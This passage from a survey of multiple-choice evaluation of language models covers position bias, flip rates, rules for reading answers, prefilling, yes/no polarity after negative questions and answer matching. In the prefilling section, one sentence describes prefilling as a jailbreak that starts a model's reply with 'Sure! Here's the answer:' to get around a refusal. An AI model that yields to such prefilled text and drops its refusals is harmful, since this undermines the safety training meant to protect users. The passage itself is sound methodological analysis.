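| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size greatly reduces position bias, and that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are markedly more robust. Their figures support this when the smallest model is compared with the others, but show no clear trend among the rest. Averaged over the four English prompts, Qwen3-32B has the smallest gap (3.8 points), compared with 4.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4. When the models answered directly, DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, which is about 200 times smaller.

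GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception. With five worked examples of reasoning in the prompt, its gap was 8.1 points, the largest of any model with that prompt. Its 20.8-point gap in Chinese was also the largest of the eight models, slightly above Qwen3-1.7B's. Li and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 is more biased outside English but do not explain either figure.

A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. If a tenth of the 1,425 questions switched between right and wrong whenever the key moved, and the switches favoured no position, the expected gap would be about 1.2 points. Chance could explain the smallest gaps in the table, such as DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 points in Spanish. Only DeepSeek-V4 had gaps below 4 points in all five languages, so the claim of robustness describes it well, provided it reasons before answering.

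The prompt had a more consistent effect than model size. "Let's think step by step" brought every model's gap to 5.1 points or less in English. Worked examples without reasoning had unpredictable effects. They raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 points to 10.1, and with them Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the key moved from A to B. Li and colleagues point out that the keys in the examples may be unevenly distributed across the letters, in which case the bias comes partly from the prompt.

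They also report that models trained to reason at length before answering show almost no position bias. They tested only two such models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, both from the same company, and charted the results without stating the size of the gaps. Thinking evened out V3.2's accuracy across the four answer positions. V4's accuracy was already nearly even with the step-by-step prompt, and thinking lowered it. The evidence that long reasoning reduces the bias on multiple-choice questions therefore comes mainly from V3.2.

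### Reasoning can balance the errors without stabilising the answers

Li and colleagues measured gaps but not flips. Hanna and Feng measured accuracy, flip rate and recall spread on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 grade-school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, using four fairly small models. These are the MMLU results when the models gave only a letter and when they reasoned before answering.

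| | Accuracy, letter only | Accuracy, reasoning | Flip rate, letter only | Flip rate, reasoning | Recall spread, letter only | Recall spread, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% | 20.3% | 13.1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% | 22.5% | 21.3% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 5.56 | 0.81 |

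Reasoning improved all three measures for GPT-4.1 mini. In Llama it raised accuracy and cut the recall spread but barely changed the flip rate. On the questions that flipped, the standard deviation of Llama's accuracy across key positions, calculated by dividing the recall spread by the flip rate, fell from about 10 points to 1.5. Llama's answers kept changing, but the changes stopped favouring particular slots. Reasoning increased Qwen's recall spread.

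Hanna and Feng warn that some of these flips may be noise rather than an effect of order. They set the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, but commercial services can still return different replies to the same prompt. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. A long chain of reasoning gives such differences more chances to change the answer. Hanna and Feng repeated some runs without reordering the options, but only on 100 questions per benchmark.

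Hanna and Feng's majority vote over rotations of the options raised MMLU accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points without reasoning. Reasoning alone raised it more for every model. Combining the two gave larger gains, bringing Llama to 70.7% and Claude Haiku to 90.3%, although GPT-4.1 mini did no better than with reasoning alone.

### Hiding the options and matching afterwards

Hanna and Feng ran the free-text test described earlier on all four models. They varied whether the model could see the options while answering, and whether the same model or a program matched the answer to an option. The program checked for identical wording, then for one text contained in the other, and then for similar meaning. The table gives accuracy on MMLU in per cent, with the flip rate in brackets.

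| | Options hidden, model matches | Options hidden, program matches | Options visible, model matches | Options visible, program matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6 (12.6) | 46.7 (0) | 84.2 (16.8) | 83.4 (16.9) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 (16.5) | 44.7 (0) | 83.0 (20.6) | 86.2 (16.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.5 (31.8) | 40.7 (0) | 73.3 (31.8) | 59.2 (29.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4 (49.4) | 37.4 (0) | 63.1 (53.8) | 59.0 (51.6) |

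The program failed mainly when the model had not seen the options and so had not used their wording. When the model saw the options and had to reply with the text of one, the program did about as well as the model matcher on GPT-4.1 mini's answers and better on Claude Haiku's. Qwen still lost 14 points, largely because the program found no match for 219 of its 1,140 answers.

When the model answers without seeing the options, all the flips come from the step that matches its text to an option. Llama matched the same text to different options on 49% of the questions when the options were reordered. For a weak model, hiding the options only moves the order effect to the matching step.

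### "All of the above"

When Hanna and Feng had the models score each option separately, options like "all of the above" created the appearance of a position bias. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was option D. On the 78 questions that include such an option, whether or not it is correct, the models did 12 to 23 points worse when they scored options separately than when they saw the whole list.

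Such options also complicate rotation. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" changes its meaning when other options move into those positions. A model that changes its answer for this reason is responding sensibly to a different question. These items make up 6.8% of the MMLU sample, so they could account for at most 6.8 percentage points of any flip rate reported above. Evaluators can avoid the problem by excluding these items or keeping their options in the original order.

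### Questions with nothing to know

With real questions, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from knowledge and how much from cues in the prompt. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) removed knowledge as a factor by building NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 "questions" of five to twenty random words. Each has four options made of random words and a correct answer chosen at random, so a model that uses no cues should score about 25%.

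Researchers gave 13 open models five worked examples and moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test questions. A model that ignored the examples and always chose the same position would average 25% across the four possible positions of the correct answer. The models averaged between 40% and 95%, so they were using the examples to work out where the correct answer would be. GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 95%, referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning, while Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them.

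(Nowak and colleagues contradict themselves about the original, random order. They write that every model scored about 25% there, but their detailed results list scores of up to 99%. No one can guess random keys that well, so the detailed results probably show a run with a fixed key under the wrong heading.)

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letter in front of each option with a dash and having the model repeat its chosen option in full. A program then finds the option closest in meaning to the reply. On NonsenseQA this brought 11 of the 13 models down to between 27% and 38%, though GPT-OSS-20B still averaged 54%. Asking for the full text helped more than the dashes did, and using both worked best.

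On real benchmarks, the method reduced the variance of accuracy across option orders to a third of its original value, on average. But in four of the five benchmarks, the worked examples again revealed the position of the correct answer, so much of the improvement came from protecting against a leak that an ordinary test would not have. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Nowak and colleagues left the examples unaltered, and the variance fell by about half. Accuracy on GPQA dropped by one point on average and by nine for GPT-OSS-20B.

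Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not try to correct position bias. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options, it left the variance unchanged on average and made some models less stable. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 9 points when letters marked the options and by 19 points when dashes did.

### A model that writes nothing

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads the question and the options in one pass and gives each option a score. The options have no labels and Laya writes no answer, so any order effect must come from position.

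Khan and L tested Laya on 951 questions with between 3 and 12 options. Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of them when the options were reordered, and its accuracy differed by 10 percentage points depending on whether the key (the answer marked correct) came first or last. It changed its answer in 54% of the third of cases where it was least confident, compared with 8% of the most confident third. A language model wrote the questions and their keys, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, but the rate of changed answers doesn't depend on the key.

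Training Laya further on 2,818 similar questions lowered the flip rate to 11.4%. When Khan and L shuffled the options during this training, the flip rate fell to 7.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training, which also raised accuracy from 69% to about 86%. A more accurate model has fewer questions on which its answer can flip. Khan and L then gave every option the same position number and prevented the options from influencing one another as the model read them. After the same training, the flip rate was 0.5% and accuracy was still 86%.

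This retraining comes close to removing the order effect at its source, but it is of limited use to evaluators because it requires access to the model's weights and produces a different model from the one they wanted to measure.

### What each remedy costs and what it leaves

| Remedy | Cost for a four-option question | Requirement | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with averaging or voting | 4 runs | None beyond the recorded answers | Effects of neighbouring options; errors that are the same in every order |
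| PriDe | About 1.15 runs | Label probabilities | Biases that vary between questions |
| Dashes and full-text answers | 1 run, about 3% more time | A program to match the text | Position bias |
| Reasoning first | 1 longer run | A model that reasons well | Flips that favour no slot |

Reordering, reasoning and full-text answers can all be used when a service returns text without probabilities, so Didenko and colleagues' claim that reordering is the only workable remedy is too strong. Reordering does address the effect of position directly and reveal which answers are unstable, while the other methods do neither when the evaluator uses a single order.

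If the budget allows several runs per question, varying the order of the options is probably better than repeating the same order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. At equal cost, mixing orders raised its agreement with human judgments slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5%.

Asking the model to reason before it answers is the easiest remedy to try, but its effect depends on the model. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked for an explanation before the answer, InstructGPT's accuracy fell on all five sets of questions, while GPT-4's rose on four. Reasoning can also help a model exploit a flaw in the prompt, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the nonsense questions. An evaluator who uses worked examples should therefore vary the position of the correct answer across them.

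The choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to report. Llama's reasoning removed most of the imbalance between slots in a single run, which helps when reporting a benchmark total. It helps little with a claim about one particular question if the answer still has an even chance of changing with the order, so the evaluator needs to see all the rotations.

### Stable answers and unprompted answers

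Even if a model chooses the same option in every order, the list of options may have influenced its answer. The list may suggest an idea that the model would not have produced otherwise, or rule out one that it would have. Reordering can't detect this because every version of the question contains the same options.

Models can be fairly consistent even on nonsense questions. With dashes for labels, Gemma-3-27B scored 27% on these questions, close to chance, but it chose the same words in 62% of pairs of runs with different key positions. Independent random guesses would agree 25% of the time. Part of the 62% agreement may come from a preference for a position, since moving the key can leave other options where they were. The repeated choices can't reflect an opinion that the model held before it saw the list.

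The same problem arises when a question has no correct answer. CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values, asks models to choose between two defensible courses of action. Didenko and colleagues report that in a spot check of six free-text replies from GPT-4, five favoured neither side. Six replies are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a forced choice would have recorded a preference each time. That preference might well have stayed the same when the options were swapped.

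## Experiments that read the same answer in two ways

Researchers can apply two reading rules to the same reply. If the rules record different choices, the difference must come from the rules, because the text is the same. Reordering the options, by contrast, changes the question and produces a new reply. Neither design can show how the printed options influenced the reply. Some of the studies below change the prompt or the reply along with the rule, which makes their results harder to interpret.

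### First token against written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and on the MMLU benchmark. They compared the option each model chose in its written reply with the label that had the highest first-token probability. To read the survey replies, they trained a small model on hand-labelled examples. It matched the annotators on 99% of test replies, while a search for fixed strings matched them on 55%.

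The models always wrote the most probable next token, which limits how the two readings can disagree. If the first token is a label, the label reading records that label, and the readings differ only if the label is actually an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", or if the model goes on to choose another option. If the reply starts with "Sure" or "The", the label reading ranks the labels even though the model started with a different token.

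On the survey questions, the readings differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The table gives the MMLU results. The Gemma figures come from the follow-up study, *Look at the Text*.

| | Readings disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
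| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

(The follow-up gives Llama 2 7B the same first-token score but 43.1% for its written answers.)

Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came later in the reply. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues also tried reading the third token for Gemma, and the second for Llama 2, whose replies began with a space. The answers read from these tokens were slightly more stable than those read from the first token, but less stable than the written answers.

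Refusals caused many of the disagreements. Llama 2 7B declined to answer 51.4% of the survey questions. "Refused" was one of the listed options, so the label reading could have recorded these refusals, but it often recorded an opinion instead. The model also refused all 895 MMLU questions on "moral scenarios", so its written answers score zero on that subject. The label reading does not show those refusals.

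The prompt could also affect one reading more than the other. When it included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's label probabilities favoured C on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt just asked for a reply starting with a letter. The written answers were much more evenly spread over the options, so an evaluator who looked only at the labels would have mistaken the sample's influence for the model's opinion.

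The written answers were generally more stable, too. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each MMLU question and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always chooses the same content. The entropy was 0.87 for Gemma's first-token answers and 0.56 for its written ones. For Llama 2 7B it was 1.04 and 0.68, and for Mistral 7B it was 0.52 for both. In Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers even had a smaller recall spread than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

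Some of this stability comes from refusals. A model that refuses a question in every order has an entropy of zero, and Llama 2 7B had a recall spread of zero on moral scenarios because it answered none of them. The comparison is fairer for Gemma, which rarely answered outside the listed options.

Molfese and colleagues checked automatic readings against human readings of 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A score of 100 is perfect agreement.

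| | No format required | Reasoning first | Format required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 |
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Model trained to extract answers (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Human readers with one another | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

These differences barely show in the benchmark scores. When no answer format was required, the models' average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU was 58.3% by label probabilities, 57.8% by pattern search and 59.7% by extraction. Label probabilities came within 1.4 points of extraction even though they often gave a different answer from the one people read in the reply.

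### Writing the start of the reply

Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight models and 14 benchmarks. Their method starts the model's reply with a phrase that leads into a label. These are the results for MMLU, where a first token is "valid" if it matches an option label.

| | Valid first tokens | With prefilling | Accuracy | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
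| Gemma 7B | 0% | 56.4% | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 89.9% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |

The accuracy columns are based only on the labels' probabilities, even when another token is more probable. Llama 3.1 8B rarely began its answer with a label, but ranking the labels by probability still gave 63.1% accuracy. Gemma 2 9B always began with "The", and its label ranking was far less informative. A low share of valid first tokens is therefore a warning sign, but evaluators can't infer from it how wrong the score is.

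A plain instruction to answer only with one of the options raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy to 70.2%, almost as high as prefilling did, but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%. Prefilling was more dependable, but it also made some results worse. It lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making, from 77.5% to 64.3%. On a test of social reasoning, it lowered Ministral's share of valid first tokens from 94.3% to 71.5%.

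Cappelletti and colleagues treat a full written reply as the gold standard and report that prefilling often matches or exceeds its accuracy, falling behind mainly on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, which need more reasoning. But they compare only accuracies, which can match even when the answers differ. If the prefilled label scores higher than the written reply, the two must disagree on some questions, and there prefilling has produced a different answer rather than a better reading of the original one.

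The distinction matters more for sensitive questions. Prefilling began as an attack on safety training. A user starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get around a refusal. An evaluator who uses prefilling to measure opinions may therefore get a choice from a model that would otherwise have refused to make one.

### How much sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring

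A poor method of reading answers can also make a model seem more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts per benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the prompts varied the instructions, the labels and the requested answer format. They read the answers in two ways. In one, they ranked the options by log-likelihood. In the other, the model wrote a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the reference answer.

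On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by log-likelihood ranged from 25%, which is no better than guessing, to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the grader. That range can't be right, because over 12 prompts it implies a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. They may have meant 1.7.) In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, this model always began its replies with "The", so the log-likelihood rule was probably comparing labels that the model was not about to write.

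Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each prompt and computed the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts. An average of 1 means that every prompt gives the same ranking.

| | Log-likelihood, four open models | Grader, same four models | Grader, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

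The first two columns of figures give the fair comparison because they cover the same models. On GPQA, more than half of the apparent improvement from 0.15 to 0.90 came from adding three commercial models. Models that are clearly stronger than the rest keep their places under any prompt, which makes the ranking look more stable. With only four models, the correlation is also coarse, since swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

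The problem was that some rules were too rigid. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rule simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and it gave the same correlation as the grader, 0.96. On NarrativeQA, which tests comprehension of stories, the rule counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference was "50 years". Using the grader instead raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

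A grader that accepted almost any reply would also produce stable scores, so Hua and colleagues had three students check the grading. The students read the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the grader agreed almost perfectly with the students' majority verdict (kappas of 0.98 to 1.00), so leniency doesn't explain the stable scores there. On NarrativeQA the kappa was 0.67, but the students agreed with one another only slightly better (0.69).

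The students' verdicts also varied across prompts in ways the total scores don't show. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts, but on GPQA only 52% did, so Gemma 2 9B answered almost half of the GPQA questions correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. The 52% may also include questions on which it switched from one wrong option to another. Hua and colleagues conclude that the prompt has minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Their evidence supports this for total scores, but not for individual answers to hard questions.

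Other automatic readers do hide inconsistency. Molfese and colleagues prepared 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose final answer named another. Their 8-billion-parameter extractor marked only 1.9% of these as having no valid answer. They also gave it replies that settled on no option. In one such test on ARC-Challenge, it still assigned an option to 68% of them, and 82% of those options matched the answer key. The extractor seems to have been answering the questions itself. A reader that does this makes an inconsistent model look more accurate and more stable.

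### Answer words against letters

Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, compared four ways of reading answers from small models that take images as well as text. They used 500 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a picture ("Is there a couch in the image?"). The first method compared the scores of the tokens "yes" and "no" at the start of the reply. The second also considered variants such as "Yes" and used the highest-scoring variant of each answer. For the other two, they added lettered options to the prompt and compared the scores of A and B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

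| | "yes" or "no" | Best-scoring variant | A = yes, B = no | A = no, B = yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 82.2 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Switching from the words to the letters lowered the scores of both SmolVLM models by more than 20 points and TinyLLaVA's by 16, but raised Qwen's by 2. This switch also changes the prompt. Only the first two readings use the same prompt, and they differ by 1 to 4 points, so the reading rule alone can't explain the large drops.

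Much of SmolVLM-256M's drop seems to come from a preference for one letter or position. In an earlier run, swapping the meanings of A and B changed its answer on 401 of the 500 questions (80%) because it gave the same letter both times, a pattern called position lock. Qwen changed its answer on only 7 of 487. SmolVLM-256M's result also depends on hardware and image processing, and its drop was 14.4 points in another run.

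More individual answers changed than the totals show. In the earlier run, switching to letters turned 221 of SmolVLM-256M's correct answers into errors and 121 of its errors into correct answers, a net loss of 100 from 342 changes.

On 104 yes-or-no questions about charts, the larger SmolVLM gained 40 correct answers and lost 39 when the reading changed, so 76% of its answers changed. (Zeng and colleagues' table of accuracies implies a net gain of two instead of one.) The model was only slightly better than chance with either reading, but guessing at random each time would have changed only about half of its answers. The higher share suggests that the two readings favoured opposite answers.

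### What "yes" means after a negative question

In all the yes-or-no studies above, the meaning of "yes" is obvious. For example, "yes" in answer to "Was what Finn did wrong?" means that it was wrong. Answers to negative questions are less clear. Someone who disagrees with Finn could answer "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with either "No" (I don't agree) or "Yes" (that's right, I don't agree).

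Linguists call an answering system polarity-based if "yes" affirms the term in the question (here, agreeing) and truth-based if "yes" confirms the negative statement. They usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based. German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting a negative statement. Speakers of the same language may use both systems, depending on the construction and the context.

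In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested how this affects measurements of moral judgment. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models judged up to 105 short stories (45 in Korean and French) about acceptable, contested and wrong acts. The questions were plain or negative, offered both terms ("wrong or right?"), or ended in "or not?". The models answered with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

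Each question also came in two wordings, one naming "wrong" and the other "right", or a similar pair of opposites. Let q₁ be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and q₂ the share that do so when it names "right". Huang and colleagues compute

judgment = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

wording bias = (q₁ − q₂) / 2.

Suppose that 70% of replies call an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" and 90% do when asked "Was it right?" The judgment is 0.80 and the wording bias is −0.10. The negative sign means that replies lean toward "no", because calling the act wrong takes a "yes" in the first wording and a "no" in the second.

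The central test reads each reply that begins with yes or no in two ways. A fixed rule interprets the opening word as if every model used the polarity-based system, while Claude Sonnet 5 reads the whole sentence and records what it asserts. If the question is "Do you not oppose what Elsa did?" and the reply is "Yes, I do not oppose it", the fixed rule counts the reply as opposition and Claude records no opposition.

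| | Plain questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a clear answer by both readings | 71,481 | 71,282 |
| Replies that the two readings record differently | 3.3% | 31.3% |
| Correlation between the two readings' story scores | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Average difference in a story's score | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The correlations are medians over the 48 combinations of model and language. After negative questions, the middle 80% of the individual correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.94. A negative correlation is possible because the fixed rule would reverse every judgment from a model that always used the truth-based system.

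Errors by the sentence reader can't explain the gap. Huang and colleagues had three other model configurations re-read a sample of the conflicting replies. These configurations agreed with the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain ones. If those rates hold beyond the sample, the opening word is misleading in about 29% of replies to negative questions and less than 2% of replies to plain ones.

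Both readings use the same text, so any difference between them comes from the reading rule. This comparison can't show whether having to start with yes or no changed what the models wrote next. To test that, Huang and colleagues compared these sentences with free sentences about the same stories. The scores correlated at 0.94 after negative questions, so the required opening made little difference to the overall pattern. In separate replies to plain questions, scores from lettered statements and free sentences correlated at 0.92, so the printed statements did not greatly change which stories the models judged more harshly. But even the free sentences answered a question that named a judgment, so they don't show whether a model would have raised the moral issue unprompted.

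### No single rule for each language

Choosing the right meaning of "yes" for each language would not fix the problem, as the next table shows. It gives the share of replies in which "yes" and "no" followed the polarity-based system, averaged over the eight models. The column headings are English examples of each construction.

| | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not oppose it?" |
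|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | – | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

In English, "yes" in reply to "Wasn't it wrong?" could mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't, but in these models' replies it nearly always meant that the act was wrong. "Yes" in reply to "Do you not oppose it?" usually meant that the model did not oppose it. If an evaluator knew in advance the share of "yes" replies that reject the negation, a share near 0 would be as easy to interpret as a share near 1. Replies are hardest to interpret when the share is near 0.5, as with the German and Korean replies to "Wasn't it wrong?"

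The share also varied between models, from 0.01 to 0.50 for English questions such as "Do you not oppose it?" In the Japanese equivalent, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly followed the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly followed the truth-based one. An evaluator who compares models by their opening words could therefore report a moral disagreement when the models differ only in how they use "yes".

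Comparison with human ratings points to the same fault in how the answers are read. Rankings of stories by opening word had an average correlation with published ratings of how wrong the acts were of 0.60 after plain questions, but only 0.25 after negative ones. For rankings by free sentences, the average was 0.63 after both. The ratings come from English speakers, so they serve as a common point of comparison, not a standard of correctness for each language.

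Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence or using lettered statements, with both orders of the statements and both wordings of the question. The letters work because each one stands for a complete statement. With letters, scores after negative questions correlated at 0.95 with scores after plain ones.

### Biases and differences that remain

Even when a rule scores every reply correctly, the results can include a bias in how the model answers. On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no", with an average wording bias of −0.11. With lettered statements, the models favoured the one listed second by an average of 0.05, which means choosing it about 55% of the time if all else is equal. They also favoured the statement that repeated the term in the question, by an average of 0.08. Reversing the order of the statements cancels the preference for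 the second place but not for the repeated term, so the evaluator also needs to ask the question in both wordings.

Letters and free sentences also agree less well on how models differ from one another. Much of the 0.92 correlation between them arises because all the models judge clear violations more harshly than acceptable acts. When Huang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each story and each model's own average, the correlation fell to 0.49.

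This affects whether a researcher can recognise a model by its judgments. For each of the 48 sets of remaining differences, Huang and colleagues looked for the most similar of the other 47. With letters, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases. Free sentences gave story scores of exactly 0 or 1 81% of the time, against 49% for letters. Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves less detail to compare, but they have not established that it causes the drop in matches.

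## Experiments that take the options away

A model that picks the right option in every order may still depend on the list to find the answer. To find out how much the list helps, researchers ask the same questions with and without the options and mark both sets of answers against one key. Scores usually fall when the options are removed and the model has to produce the answer itself. With the seasons question, a model that has never linked the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis might still reach C by ruling out sunspots and ocean currents, by recognising a phrase it would not have produced, or by picking up on some difference in how the options are written.

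### Answering from the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of the options reveals about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on lists of options it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
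|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Adding options did not make the lists harder for the trained model to solve. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, which raised the number of options from four to ten. If we assume that the model solves some lists and guesses at random on the rest, it solved 19% of the lists in MMLU and 34% in MMLU-Pro. The model also scored 87% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, which is an older benchmark whose options were known to give answers away. This was higher than its score on HellaSwag itself.

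These figures show how much a model can extract from the options after training on similar lists. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can use cues in the options may also ignore them when it can see the question.

Some lists of options contain cues that models can use even without training. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct description 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper, compared with 25% by chance. The question had the same generic wording every time, so the cues must have come from the options.

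Other cues come from the question and options together. In *EgoSchema*, a benchmark of questions about videos, one item asks which two materials someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one option names two. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered it correctly without the video. Across six video benchmarks, the model kept about half of its accuracy, or 29% of its margin above chance, without the videos. Shuffling the options changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so a model with very little position bias can still benefit from seeing the options.

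### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The model under test receives only the question and responds in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the response and a reference answer (the text of the correct option), and judges whether the response means the same as the reference.

The second model therefore doesn't have to determine whether the reply is true, as a grader without a reference must. Determining that is usually harder than comparing the reply with a reference. But if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, for example, it is easier to look for the loop than to compare the drawing with a reference drawing.

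Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, which has a multiple-choice version and free answers that a program can check. They collected answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each method's verdicts with the program's on the free answers. The table gives agreement as Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

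| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Grading by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring of the option texts | 0.07 |

The 0.26 for multiple choice means that choosing the right option does not reliably show whether the model could produce the answer. Marking errors do not explain the figure, since a program can mark letters perfectly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with the options and wrong without them.

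When the model judged each option separately, it got about 50% of the questions right, close to the 52% it scored when answer matching graded its free answers. But with these accuracies, a π of 0.43 means that the two methods gave different verdicts on about 28% of the questions.

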